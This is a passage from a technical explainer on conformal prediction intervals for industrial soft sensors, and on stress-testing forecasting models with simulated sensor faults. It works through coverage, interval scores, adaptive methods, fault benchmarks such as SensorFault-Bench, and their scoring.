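The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration errors and the new error is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution satisfy this. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) compares exchangeability to a stable, in-control process.

Successive plant readings tend to be similar, so a model's errors on them often are too. If the last five estimates were too high, the next one probably will be as well. This dependence may reduce coverage only slightly if it fades quickly. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) shows that the coverage shortfall stays below a small bound when dependence is weak. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) cites a result that puts the loss of coverage on the order of √(t_mix/n), where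 n is the number of calibration errors and t_mix is roughly the time it takes for the influence of past values to fade. Quadrupling n would halve that figure.

A change in the process can reduce coverage much more. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the intervals extend 2 grams per litre either side of the estimate. If a new strain of fungus then makes the estimates 2 grams per litre too low on average, coverage drops from 90% to about 50%. The intervals stay as wide as before, so nothing on the operator's screen shows that they have become unreliable.

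### Checking the intervals

Engineers check prediction intervals on data not used for training or calibration. They measure coverage, which is the share of true values that fall inside the intervals, and mean width, which shows how informative the intervals are. They need both measures because very wide intervals can have perfect coverage and still be too vague to be useful.

The interval score combines them. For an interval from l to u and a true value y, El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, give it as

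score = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(0, l − y) + (2/α) × max(0, y − u)

Lower scores are better. The score is the width of the interval, plus a penalty if the observed value falls outside it. At α = 0.1, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the value to the nearest end of the interval.

| 90% interval | True value | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [18, 22] | 21 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| [18, 22] | 23 | 4 | (2/0.1) × 1 = 20 | 24 |
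| [16, 24] | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The method with the lower average score over many predictions is better. If intervals of width 4 miss once in ten predictions, by 1 unit, their average score is 6, compared with 8 for intervals of width 8 that never miss. If the narrower intervals miss twice in ten, by 1 unit each time, both methods average 8.

Coverage measured on a finite sample is uncertain. With 100 independent predictions and a true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If misses come in runs, with a lag-one correlation of 0.5, those 100 predictions carry only about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the standard error rises to about 5 points. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) derives the distribution of measured coverage for dependent data and shows that very strong dependence can make it non-normal,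 so the usual error margins would be wrong.

Average coverage can also meet its target when coverage in one operating mode is too low. Suppose the target is 90% and a plant spends 80% of its time in mode A, where coverage is 95%, and 20% in mode B, where it is 70%. Average coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, but the intervals in mode B miss the true value 30% of the time. If each mode has enough reference measurements, engineers can report coverage and calibrate the intervals separately for each one.

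Misses can also cluster in time. To detect this, El Halabi and Brandt calculate the miss rate in every run of 100 or 250 consecutive predictions and report the largest deviation from the target miss rate α. If a model misses 100 times in 1,000 predictions but 60 of those misses fall within one run of 100, its overall coverage is still 90%, although its miss rate in that run is 60%.

### Weighting the calibration errors

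When the mix of operating conditions changes, engineers can give more weight to calibration errors from conditions that have become more common. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives the weight as the ratio of the new to the old input distribution:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration errors come from mode A and 20 from mode B, and the plant will now spend half its time in each. Each error from mode A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each error from mode B gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The half-width is then roughly the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total.

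This correction assumes that the relation between the inputs and the true value has stayed the same, so it cannot account for concept drift. It also cannot help in a state with no calibration errors, because there is nothing to weight. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, notes that the guarantee requires the true ratio, which engineers have to estimate in practice. Choi also used estimated weights to adjust the model's predictions themselves. This adjustment made the intervals about 30% shorter in a simulation that matched the method's assumptions, but it reduced coverage substantially when the inputs carried little information about the change.

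Weights can instead depend on the age of each error, so that recent errors count more. A sliding window is a simple version that keeps only the latest n errors. It needs no model of how the inputs changed and can respond to concept drift, but it requires a steady supply of reference measurements.

Diniz and colleagues tested sliding windows on an ore conveyor at a copper plant. The belt scale that measures the flow of ore is well downstream of the feeder, so its readings come too late for good control. A soft sensor estimates the flow earlier by applying a linear formula to the last ten readings of the first belt's motor current. The data were recorded every second for a single day. The researchers compared windows of 10 to 100 errors in runs of 1,000 data points, with a 95% target.

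| Window | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| 40 errors | 84.9% | 243.97 tonnes per hour |
| 100 errors | 95.3% | 286.62 tonnes per hour |

Diniz and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off between the faster response of short windows and the more reliable coverage of long ones. Exchangeable errors would have given about 95% coverage with either window. The shortfall therefore suggests that errors one second apart were too similar, and 40 seconds of data contained too little variety. The smallest window also had only 10 errors, fewer than the 19 that a 95% interval requires.

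As written, the method wrongly includes each estimate's own error in the window used to set that estimate's interval, although the error would not yet be known in use. With 100 errors in the window, the effect on coverage is probably small, about one percentage point if the errors are exchangeable. The researchers also lined up the current and scale readings to remove the delay between them, but a working system would have to wait for the ore to reach the scale. They simulated the method on a laptop, where it took less than 0.1 seconds, and left a plant trial for later.

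### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed a way to correct intervals from their own hits and misses in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The method replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working value αₜ and updates it after each reference measurement:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ sets the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the working value from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.02 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.082, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it from 0.1 to 0.102, which narrows the next interval slightly or leaves it unchanged. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working value settles at a level where one prediction in ten misses.

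With 99 fixed calibration errors, the interval's half-width starts at the 90th smallest error. Five misses in a row move it to the 92nd, 94th, 96th, 98th and then 99th smallest. A sixth consecutive miss pushes αₜ below zero, and the interval becomes infinitely wide. If αₜ rises above 1, the interval is empty.

The method guarantees the long-run frequency of misses without assuming anything about the data. With these settings, the miss rate over T checked predictions lies within 46/T of 10%. After 1,000 checked predictions, the miss rate is therefore between 5.4% and 14.6%. A plant with two laboratory results a day would need 500 days to check that many predictions.

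The guarantee covers only the average over the stream, not any single prediction, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual one for this reason. In principle, a system could meet it by giving an infinite interval nine times in ten and an empty one the tenth time. The misses may also all occur in the same operating mode.

Late or infrequent reference measurements slow the method down. In the penicillin plant of Goldrick and colleagues, a laboratory sample every 12 hours allows two updates a day. Observing six misses in a row therefore takes about three days, during which the soft sensor makes 360 estimates. The guarantee also covers only the one in 60 estimates that the laboratory checks, and these may not represent the rest.

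Nobody can check a six-hour forecast until six hours have passed. El Halabi and Brandt show that when each update uses the result of a prediction τ steps old, the method behaves like τ separate sequences that take turns, each updated only from its own results. The bound grows from 46/T to 46τ/T. For hourly forecasts six hours ahead, it is 276/T, or about 3 percentage points after a year. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) finds a similar effect in a related method, where terms in the coverage guarantee grow by a factor of D if results arrive up to D rounds late.

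How much a delay matters depends on how long past errors remain informative. If errors have a lag-one correlation of 0.95, the correlation is still 0.77 after 5 steps but only 0.13 after 40. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the memory of the process, L = −1/ln(0.95), or about 19.5 steps here. They tested only simulated errors, with delays of 1 to 40 steps. For errors with this simple form of dependence, the ratio explained the quality of the intervals much better than the delay alone. It explained less when the size of the errors fluctuated over time or when the process switched between regimes.

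### Retraining the model as well

Wider intervals reflect a deteriorating model's larger errors but don't make its predictions more accurate. Gao and colleagues at the chemical company Merck studied what happens when engineers also retrain the model. They used five years of records from about 1,200 batches of a chipmaking chemical. During that time, a supplier moved production of a raw material to another site, and the process also drifted gradually. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicted one quality value of the finished product from raw-material test results and environmental conditions.

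Without retraining, many errors were larger than the control range, the band in which the factory tries to keep the quality value. Retraining after every 100 batches helped only a little. Retraining after every 5 batches, roughly every ten days at this plant's pace, cut the number of these large errors by about 80%. Coverage of the 90% intervals also rose with more frequent retraining, but it approached 90% only when the model was retrained every 5 batches. On that schedule, the mean interval width settled at about half the control range.

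The researchers used CV+, a variant of conformal prediction that trains several models on overlapping parts of the data and so needs no separate calibration set. This suits a factory that makes three or four batches a week. The proven minimum coverage for CV+ is only about 1 − 2α, or 80% here, although the researchers describe the coverage guarantee as preserved. Coverage is usually close to the target when the data are stable.

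Coverage also varied with batch quality, which the average concealed. Gao and colleagues sorted the batches by their true quality value into 20 equal groups. Coverage exceeded 90% in most of the middle groups but fell below 90% near the control limits, where reliable intervals matter most. The drop was greatest near the upper limit, where the model's errors were also larger. The researchers think the most likely cause is an unrecorded factor that affects quality.

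In the study, the model's single predictions identified in advance 1.9% of the batches that ended up outside the control limits. When the researchers flagged every batch whose prediction interval crossed a limit, they caught more than 80%. However, they do not report how many good batches this rule flagged, and it could raise many false alarms. For example, an interval half as wide as the control range crosses a limit whenever the prediction lies in the outer half of that range. A fairer comparison would have adjusted the threshold for single predictions until both methods flagged the same number of batches.

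### Conformal control charts

Ordinary control charts often place their limits three standard deviations from the mean, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.27% if the data are normally distributed. Burger replaces these limits with conformal ones. The engineer records values from a period when the process was stable, measures how far each lies from the median, and uses the ranking rule from split conformal prediction to set a threshold. A later value farther from the median than this threshold sets off an alarm. The data need not be normally distributed, but they must be exchangeable. At a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, the method also needs at least 370 stable readings.

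Another version plots a model's prediction interval over time. If the model estimates its own uncertainty, the interval widens in unfamiliar or noisy conditions, and Burger proposes treating a sudden widening as an early warning. A third chart combines many sensors into one number, the share of normal readings at least as unusual as the current one. Burger tested the charts only on simulated data, including bell-shaped and skewed values with a shift in the mean, and leaves trials in real factories for future work.

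### Assuming that the sensors stay the same

Adaptive methods need new reference measurements, and input weighting fails if the relation between inputs and true value changes. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, considers a plant that has no new reference measurements but has reason to trust its sensors. Write Y for the true value, Z for the sensor reading and C for conditions such as the ambient temperature. The method assumes

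P_new(Z | Y, C) = P_old(Z | Y, C)

Under this assumption, a sensor's response to a given true value in given conditions stays the same, although the true values may change. For example, a new operating regime may expose a pressure sensor to higher pressures without changing its response to any particular pressure.

The software uses old data with reference measurements to estimate how the sensor responds, then looks for the distribution of true values that would produce the new readings. For example, if a reading is twice the true value plus noise with a mean of zero, and new readings average 2, the true values must average 1. The software uses the estimated distribution to estimate weights for the old calibration errors, and can also use it to adjust the predictions.

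Input weighting assumes that the relation from reading to true value has stayed the same, but the readings cannot confirm this. In one of Choi's examples, the true value originally has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the sensor adds noise with a variance of 1. The mean reading later rises from 0 to 2. Two explanations fit the new readings perfectly. If the sensor response is stable, the mean true value is now 2. If the relation from reading to true value is stable instead, the mean true value is now 1.

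A weak sensor also limits the method. In another calculation, the sensor's reading changes by only a quarter of a unit for each unit of the true value, and the software estimates the new mean and variance from 2,000 readings. Coverage is then about 84% instead of 90%, even with unlimited calibration data.

Choi tested the method on 7,344 hourly records of air quality. A model predicted carbon monoxide from five inexpensive sensors, with a 90% target.

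| Calibration data → new data | No adjustment | Input weighting | Stable-sensor method | New reference measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays → weekends | 86.7% | 88.7% | 89.4% | 89.2% |
| Spring → autumn | 75.1% | 73.3% | 70.8% | 89.9% |
| Spring 2004 → spring 2005 | 43.7% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 88.6% |

The stable-sensor method worked for the small change between weekdays and weekends, made coverage worse between spring and autumn, and left about half the true values outside the intervals after a year. Recalibrating with new reference measurements, without changing the model, brought coverage close to 90% each time, but after a year the intervals had to be more than twice as wide as those of the stable-sensor method. The dataset's documentation reports sensor drift, which would break the assumption that the sensors are stable. Choi cautions that the failures could also have come from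 the rough grouping of weather conditions, a poorly fitting model or dependence between readings.

When a sensor ages, the adjustment can be worse than making no adjustment. In the example with a mean reading of 2, suppose the process has not changed and the sensor has begun to read 2 units too high. The original model's estimates are then 1 unit too high on average. The stable-sensor method treats the higher readings as a change in the process and raises its estimates further, so they are 2 units too high.

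## How are sensor faults simulated and a model's loss of accuracy scored?

Engineers use drift monitors and prediction intervals once a model is running, but they do stress tests before installation, on recorded data with simulated sensor faults. The results depend on which faults they choose, how severe the faults are, and how they turn the model's errors into a score.

### Worst-case search and formal proof

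Much of the research on robustness has focused on the worst possible inputs instead of likely ones. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the inputs, calculated to make the model's error as large as possible. Projected gradient descent, a common method, repeatedly moves each input a small step in the direction that raises the error. After each step, it pulls any input that has left the permitted range back into it.

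This search finds combinations of errors that broken sensors rarely produce. Suppose a linear model adds up 100 readings, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and every reading is wrong by 0.1. In the worst case, all readings with a positive weight are too high and all others are too low, so the prediction is off by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the signs of the errors are random, the prediction is typically off by only √100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. In the Industrial AI Robustness Card, Windmann and colleagues prefer realistic faults for this reason.

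Formal verification proves that a model's output stays within limits for every input in a stated range. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, applied it to a network that estimates a battery's charge from five signals over 30 time steps. They took the set of all inputs that the permitted noise could produce and calculated, layer by layer, a set certain to contain every possible output. The network passed a check if the whole output set lay within 5% of the true charge.

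The network passed all 100 checks with noise of up to 10% of the mean on one signal. With noise on all five signals, it passed all 100 at 1% and none at 2.5%. A failed check does not prove that the network would go wrong, because the calculated set of outputs is larger than the true set.

The proofs also take time, averaging 0.7 seconds per check when noise affected one reading of one signal and 92 seconds when 5% noise affected every reading of all five signals. For a second network, which predicts the remaining life of a turbine engine from 17 signals, Pal and colleagues dropped the case with noise in every reading because it took too much computation and they thought such noise unlikely in industry. That network never passed more than 13 of 100 checks, but it was inaccurate to begin with, and a prediction far from the true value fails the check even without noise.

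A worst-case search is useful where tampering is a concern, and it can expose weaknesses that nobody thought to list as faults. Engineers can also add worst-case perturbations to the training data to make a model less sensitive. A proof is most useful when the network is small and the noise limit has a physical meaning, such as the accuracy on an instrument's data sheet. It covers every combination of errors within that limit, not just those sampled in a stress test.

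Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared the speed and scalability of verification tools on identical hardware. Randomized smoothing scales better than most verification methods. It averages a model's predictions over many noisy copies of the input and calculates how far that average can move if the input changes by a given amount. However, Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, call the method under-explored for models that predict a number, as soft sensors and most forecasters do. They tested their own version on rotated images of handwritten digits.

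### Eight simulated faults

SensorFault-Bench is the public test suite that Windmann and colleagues describe in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*. It covers a wind turbine, an electricity transformer, urban air quality and freeway traffic. Each forecasting model receives the last 96 hourly readings from every channel, and the software adds one fault at a time.

To apply the same faults to any sensor, the software first rescales each channel by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. A severity s between 0 and 1 then sets the strength θ of the fault:

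θ(s) = θ₀ + s(θ₁ − θ₀)

θ₀ has no effect and θ₁ is the strongest setting. The table shows how the strongest settings would affect a temperature sensor with a training mean of 70 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C.

| Group | Fault | Strongest setting | Effect on the temperature sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Drift | Every reading rises by 0.75 standard deviations | All readings are 3 °C too high |
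| Value | Attenuation | Distance from the mean shrinks to 25% | 78 °C becomes 72 °C |
| Value | Noise | Random errors with a standard deviation of 1 | Readings are typically off by 4 °C |
| Value | Spike | One reading rises by 7.5 standard deviations | One reading is 30 °C too high |
| Timing | Stretch | Half the window runs at a fifth of normal speed | 48 readings show about 10 hours of change |
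| Timing | Compression | Half the window runs at ten times normal speed | Readings race ahead, then repeat the last value |
| Availability | Stuck sensor | One value replaces 95 of the 96 readings | The temperature seems constant for four days |
| Availability | Missing data | All channels lose 48 readings at once | The last value before the gap fills two days |

The fault called "drift" is a constant offset within the window. This approximates a probe that loses a tenth of a degree a week fairly well, because its error hardly changes in four days, but it does not represent a probe that moves several degrees in a day. The offset and the spike are always positive. When the researchers made both negative, the ranking of the models by their error during faults stayed the same.

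The benchmark applies attenuation to the rescaled data, which pulls readings towards the training mean, where training examples are usually most common. Many instruments fail differently. For example, a transmitter that loses a quarter of its signal would turn 80 °C into 60 °C.

The timing faults imitate clocks that run at the wrong rate or fall out of step. Suppose the true readings are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Stretching them by a factor of two gives 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Compressing them by the same factor gives 10, 30, 50, 50 and 50, because the readings run out and the software repeats the final value. At the strongest setting, this repeated value fills 86% of the affected segment on average, so severe compression is very similar to a stuck sensor.

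The two availability faults, missing data and stuck sensors, also look alike within a single channel, because the software fills each gap with the last valid reading, as many live systems do. Missing data affects all channels at once, imitating an outage of the whole system, while stuck sensors freeze separately and at different times. The model gets no signal that a value is missing, so the benchmark cannot measure how well it would do if the plant's software marked the gaps.

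For every fault except missing data, severity also sets how many channels are faulty. With m continuous channels, the number is

k(s) = 1 + ⌊s(⌈m/2⌉ − 1)⌋ for s > 0

where the brackets mean rounding down and up. On the wind turbine, with 65 channels, a severity of 0.5 affects 17 of them and a severity of 1 affects 33. A drift of severity 0.5 therefore adds 0.375 standard deviations to 17 channels. If the error rises with severity, the score alone cannot show whether larger offsets or more faulty sensors caused it.

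*Quantifying Robustness*, an earlier benchmark by Windmann and colleagues, applied ten faults to a tenth of the sensors. Eight were early versions of the faults in the table. The other two affected signals with a few fixed states, such as a valve that is either open or closed. One set the signal to an invalid state, and the other made it flicker between two valid ones.

### Separate faults for training

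Engineers can make a model more robust by adding simulated faults to its training data. If they then test it on the same faults, a good score may mean only that the model has learned to recognise those particular patterns. SensorFault-Bench therefore has a second set of seven faults for training only:

- offsets that grow over time, either in a straight line or along a curve
- readings that are up to twice as large as they should be, either throughout or increasingly
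- readings cut off or compressed beyond a limit, as when an instrument reaches the end of its range
- short bursts of lost data

The researchers also chose each model's settings by its error on fault-free validation data, so no test fault could influence that choice.

The two sets of faults are closely similar. A growing offset resembles a constant one, and bursts of lost data resemble a longer gap. Good results after such training would suggest that a model can cope with variations on familiar faults, but would be weak evidence about how it handles an entirely different kind.

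### Why the forecast target stays the same

The software changes only the model's inputs. For the wind turbine, it may freeze some of the last 96 hours of readings, but it still compares the forecast with the power the turbine produced in the next six hours. Any change in the error must then come from the fault. If the software also froze the target, a model would score well by predicting what the broken sensor would show. The same approach works for a soft sensor, with the laboratory result as the fixed target.

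This design rules out several kinds of failure:

- **Process changes.** A record made with one raw material cannot show what the plant would have produced with another. Finding out requires a simulator or data from a real change.
- **Faulty target sensors.** If the power meter itself goes wrong and stays wrong, the recorded power is no longer a valid target.
- **Combined faults.** Two faults together may do more harm than their separate scores suggest, for example if a model relies on one sensor when another fails.
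- **Control-loop effects.** A false reading can make a controller change the process itself, but the record contains only what happened while the sensor was working.

The last of these matters most in process plants, where many of a model's inputs come from sensors that controllers also use. For those sensors, a stress test shows how the model would respond to a false reading if the plant did not react to it.

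The 2025 benchmark made one exception, for missing data. The model had to forecast from the last available reading, so the period it predicted also changed. Windmann and colleagues found that removing more data sometimes lowered the error, which they attribute to regular cycles in the data. Because the clean and disturbed errors come from different periods, one may be lower simply because its period is easier to predict.

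### Two ways to score the damage

Both benchmarks measure error as mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and true values. The clean error is the error without a fault.

In the 2025 benchmark, Windmann and colleagues calculate a ratio for each window of data and each severity:

r = (clean error + ε) / (disturbed error + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. They average r over all windows and severities to get a score R for each fault, then multiply the scores:

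R_total = R₁ × R₂ × … × R₁₀

A score of 1 means the faults caused no net loss of accuracy, and a score near 0 means at least one fault caused a large loss or several caused moderate losses.

SensorFault-Bench averages the errors before dividing. For each fault p, degradation is

D_p = mean disturbed error / mean clean error

A degradation of 1 means no harm, and higher values are worse. The overall score is the largest of the eight values. The researchers also report the clean error and the fault-time error, which is the mean disturbed error under that worst fault. Because the errors are squared, a degradation of 2 means that the typical error, in the sensor's own units, is √2 times as large, an increase of about 41%.

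The order of averaging and dividing can change the verdict, as in this example with two windows:

| | Clean error | Disturbed error | Clean ÷ disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window A | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Window B | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Mean | 0.505 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The fault raises the mean error by only 19% (0.60/0.505 = 1.19), although the mean of the ratios, 0.50, suggests that it roughly doubles the error.

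The 2025 score gives both windows equal weight, so a tenfold increase in a tiny error counts heavily. This weighting makes sense if operators depend on very precise predictions in quiet periods. The 2026 score mostly reflects window B, where the errors are large. It is more useful if an error of 0.10 does no damage anywhere in the plant.

Averaging ratios can also hide a loss of accuracy when a fault happens to bring a bad prediction closer to the truth. Suppose the error becomes ten times larger in nine windows and ten times smaller in the tenth. The ratios are 0.1 nine times and 10 once, so their mean is 1.09. The model looks perfectly robust even though the fault made nine of the ten predictions much worse.

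Products of per-fault scores are hard to compare when the sets of faults differ. A model that scores 0.9 on every fault gets 0.59 over five faults, 0.43 over eight and 0.35 over ten. In the 2025 benchmark, the two faults for on-off signals can lower the score only on datasets that have such signals.

Scoring a model by its worst fault avoids this compounding but ignores the other seven faults. The score also depends on how strong each fault is, since a larger spike could make spikes the worst fault for every model. Two models may also have different worst faults. An engineer mainly worried about frozen sensors should compare the models' errors under that fault.

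### Why a poor model can look robust

Degradation can also be written as

D = 1 + added error / clean error

The same added error therefore produces a smaller degradation in a model that was already inaccurate. On the traffic data, a simple rule that repeats the previous day's pattern had a degradation of 1.21, compared with 1.68 for PatchTST, a neural network. Missing data was the worst fault for both, raising the rule's error from 1.270 to 1.537 and the network's from 0.453 to 0.759. The network with the fault was still more accurate than the rule without it.

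Every relative score has this problem, including the one from 2025. When the goal is to choose a model to install, Windmann and colleagues give priority to the fault-time error for judging how large the errors are, and read it together with the other two figures. They add that a plant also needs to see errors for each channel and each forecast horizon, with limits based on the consequences of a wrong prediction.

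Averaging over severities can hide how much damage the strongest fault does. If a sensor offset adds to the squared error in proportion to the square of its severity, its average effect over all severities is a third of its effect at full strength. An average degradation of 1.2 would then mean 1.6 at severity 1, even if the number of faulty sensors stayed the same. A curve of error against severity shows the error at full strength and the severity at which the error becomes unacceptable.

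### How strong should the faults be?

The strongest settings in SensorFault-Bench are standard test conditions, and some are based on earlier studies. Aerospace engineers have reported constant offsets of 1.2 to 60% of a sensor's nominal value and signals reduced to between 0.3 and 0.7 of their true size. The researchers chose the limits for the timing faults and the cap of half the channels themselves. The settings are not estimates of how often faults occur in practice.

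The same severity can also mean different physical errors for different sensors. Suppose a controller holds a vessel's temperature so steady that its standard deviation is 0.2 °C, and the model reads a second probe that the controller does not use. The benchmark's strongest drift is then only 0.15 °C. If technicians often find such probes to be 1 °C off, an ordinary fault is nearly seven times as large as the strongest one simulated.

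Engineers can replace the standard settings with ones from their own plant. Calibration records show how far off each probe was when a technician checked it, and the data archive shows how long gaps and frozen readings lasted. If the largest recorded offset is 1.5 °C, that becomes severity 1. If half of the recorded offsets are below 0.3 °C, half of the simulated offsets should have a severity below 0.2.

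The mix of mild and severe faults can change which model looks best. The standard test draws all severities equally often. Windmann and colleagues also tried drawing mild faults more often, which lowered the average severity from 1/2 to 1/3. This changed which model had the lowest error during faults on two of the four datasets, although the difference was negligible on one of them.

Maintenance records contain only the faults that somebody noticed. A small offset that nobody found for a year will be missing, so it is sensible to test somewhat beyond the recorded range. The records may also show which sensors fail together. On one buoy, a low battery voltage affected every temperature sensor of the same type, whereas the benchmark picks the affected channels at random. However, scores from a test tailored to one plant are no longer comparable with published ones.

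### When real data are better

For the Industrial AI Robustness Card, Windmann and colleagues recommend testing on real slices of data where possible, such as particular batches, machines or operating modes, and simulating faults when records of near-failures are scarce. Data from a week when a probe was known to be faulty include what a simulation leaves out, such as the controller's reaction, the operators' response and any other faults at the time.

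Real slices are harder to interpret, though, because there are usually no fault-free readings for the same week. A higher error could come from the fault or from an unusual week. A simulated fault has a known size and an exact fault-free counterpart. If a second probe in the same place kept working during a real fault, engineers can run the model once with each probe's readings and compare the errors.

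Recorded faults can also be used to test the simulation. If two models rank one way under simulated drift and the other way during real drift, the simulation is unreliable for choosing between them at that plant. Windmann and colleagues leave such field comparisons to future studies. Testing a model on a new strain or raw material requires real batches or a simulator. Adding sensor faults to old records is not enough, because the relation between the inputs and the true value has changed.

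## What have stress tests found?

Most early stress tests on sensor data involved classification, in which a model assigns a stretch of readings to a class, such as "good part" or "defective part". *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings* (Benedick, Robert and Le Traon, 2021) searched 1,417 papers on this task and found only three that tested models on artificially disturbed data.

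One study covered seven algorithms and 20 public sensor datasets. The researchers kept the 53 models with an accuracy above 90% and disturbed the test data in two ways. They swapped up to 20% of the readings with others up to ten places away, to imitate a network that delivers readings in the wrong order. They also deleted up to 20% of the readings and filled each gap with the average of its neighbours, to imitate lost readings.

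With the gaps filled, only five models lost more than 1 percentage point of accuracy. Swapped readings reduced accuracy more. At the strongest setting, two deep convolutional networks lost about 30 points on average, while three simpler networks lost 3 to 5. However, the simpler networks had reached 90% accuracy on only four to seven of the datasets, so the averages are not directly comparable.

The ranking changed when the researchers used their own data from a model factory, where a light sensor identified parts by colour. *Towards a Unified and Robust Data-Driven Approach* (Benedick, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports losses of up to about 17 points for one of the simpler networks and about 1 point for one of the deep ones. The researchers also trained decision trees to predict whether swapped readings would harm a model, based on features of the dataset such as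 its length and number of classes. On the factory data, the trees were right for neural networks in only 12 to 43% of cases, which is worse than guessing. Engineers therefore cannot rely on results from other datasets and have to test models on their own data.

*Measuring the Robustness of ML Models Against Data Quality Issues* (Dix, Manca and colleagues, 2023) tested industrial time-series classifiers with faults that grew gradually stronger. Later forecasting benchmarks use the same idea.

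### Nine forecasters in 2025

For their 2025 benchmark, Windmann and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models of nine types. The six datasets came from electricity customers, transformers, a public water supply and two water test rigs, with the transformer data included at two sampling rates. Each model used 90 time steps to forecast the next 30. The researchers kept the version of each model with the lowest validation error on each dataset.

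The table gives averages over the six datasets, with the standard deviation between datasets after the ± sign. Higher robustness scores are better.

| Model | Type | Test error | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | Linear | 0.259 ± 0.181 | 0.275 ± 0.246 |
| Informer | Transformer | 0.355 ± 0.201 | 0.475 ± 0.267 |
| Transformer | Transformer | 0.358 ± 0.212 | 0.475 ± 0.258 |
| RIMs | Modular recurrent | 0.387 ± 0.225 | 0.589 ± 0.286 |
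| MLP | Simple neural network | 0.392 ± 0.246 | 0.458 ± 0.249 |
| TCN | Convolutional | 0.436 ± 0.283 | 0.450 ± 0.281 |
| GRU | Recurrent | 0.462 ± 0.321 | 0.595 ± 0.354 |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 0.502 ± 0.368 | 0.641 ± 0.341 |
| Mamba | State-space | 0.718 ± 0.730 | 0.519 ± 0.380 |

DLinear, which forecasts with weighted sums of past readings, had the lowest error and the lowest robustness score. The LSTM, a recurrent network that processes readings one at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones, had almost twice DLinear's error but the highest robustness score. Windmann and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks rely more on recent readings, so faults earlier in the window affect them less.

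A rough estimate suggests that DLinear would usually remain more accurate than the LSTM when a sensor fails, despite its lower robustness score. The overall score multiplies up to ten per-fault scores, so if all ten faults did equal damage, DLinear would score about 0.88 on each and the LSTM about 0.96. Dividing the clean errors by these scores gives errors of roughly 0.29 for DLinear and 0.52 for the LSTM under a typical fault. The estimate is rough because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages.

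The scores also varied greatly between datasets. The LSTM beat DLinear by 0.37 on average, but their standard deviations were 0.34 and 0.25, so the LSTM may have been more robust on only some of them. The paper describes Mamba as poor in both accuracy and robustness, but Mamba's score of 0.519 was the fourth highest, above both transformers.

Missing data did the most harm overall, and the recurrent networks and Mamba were least affected by it. In one example with DLinear on a water-treatment rig, wrong sampling rates did no harm, but outliers and flickering on-off signals clearly reduced accuracy.

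The benchmark also provides an unplanned test of how the models perform on later data, because its test data came from a later period than its validation data. From validation to test, DLinear's error rose by 19%, from 0.217 to 0.259, while the LSTM's rose by 95%, from 0.258 to 0.502. Some increase is normal because the researchers had chosen the models by their validation error. Even so, the LSTM did much worse on later data despite having withstood simulated faults best, so a good fault score shouldn't be taken as evidence that a model will cope with a changing process.

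### Does clean error pick the right model?

Windmann and colleagues used SensorFault-Bench to compare seven forecasters on four datasets. They trained five on each dataset: DLinear, a GRU, the convolutional network ModernTCN, the transformer PatchTST, and TSMixer, which is built from simple neural-network layers. The other two were a rule that repeats the last value or the previous day's pattern, and Chronos-2, a large pretrained model.

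An engineer who looked only at clean error would have chosen the model in the second column below. Fault-time error is each model's error under its own worst fault.

| Dataset | Lowest clean error | Fault-time error of that model | Lowest fault-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | GRU, 0.281 | 0.352 | GRU, 0.352 |
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN, 0.336 | 0.397 | GRU, 0.368 |
| Transformer | PatchTST, 0.431 | 0.566 | DLinear, 0.548 |
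| Traffic | PatchTST, 0.453 | 0.759 | ModernTCN, 0.728 |

On the air-quality dataset, the model with the lowest error on clean data also had the lowest error during faults. On each of the other three datasets, the model with the lowest clean-data error had an error during faults 3 to 8% above the lowest.

The wind turbine results show most clearly why stress tests are useful. Without faults, the GRU had a slightly higher error (0.346) than ModernTCN (0.336) and DLinear (0.340). Under each model's worst sensor fault, the GRU had the lowest error of the three, at 0.368, compared with 0.397 for ModernTCN and 0.428 for DLinear.

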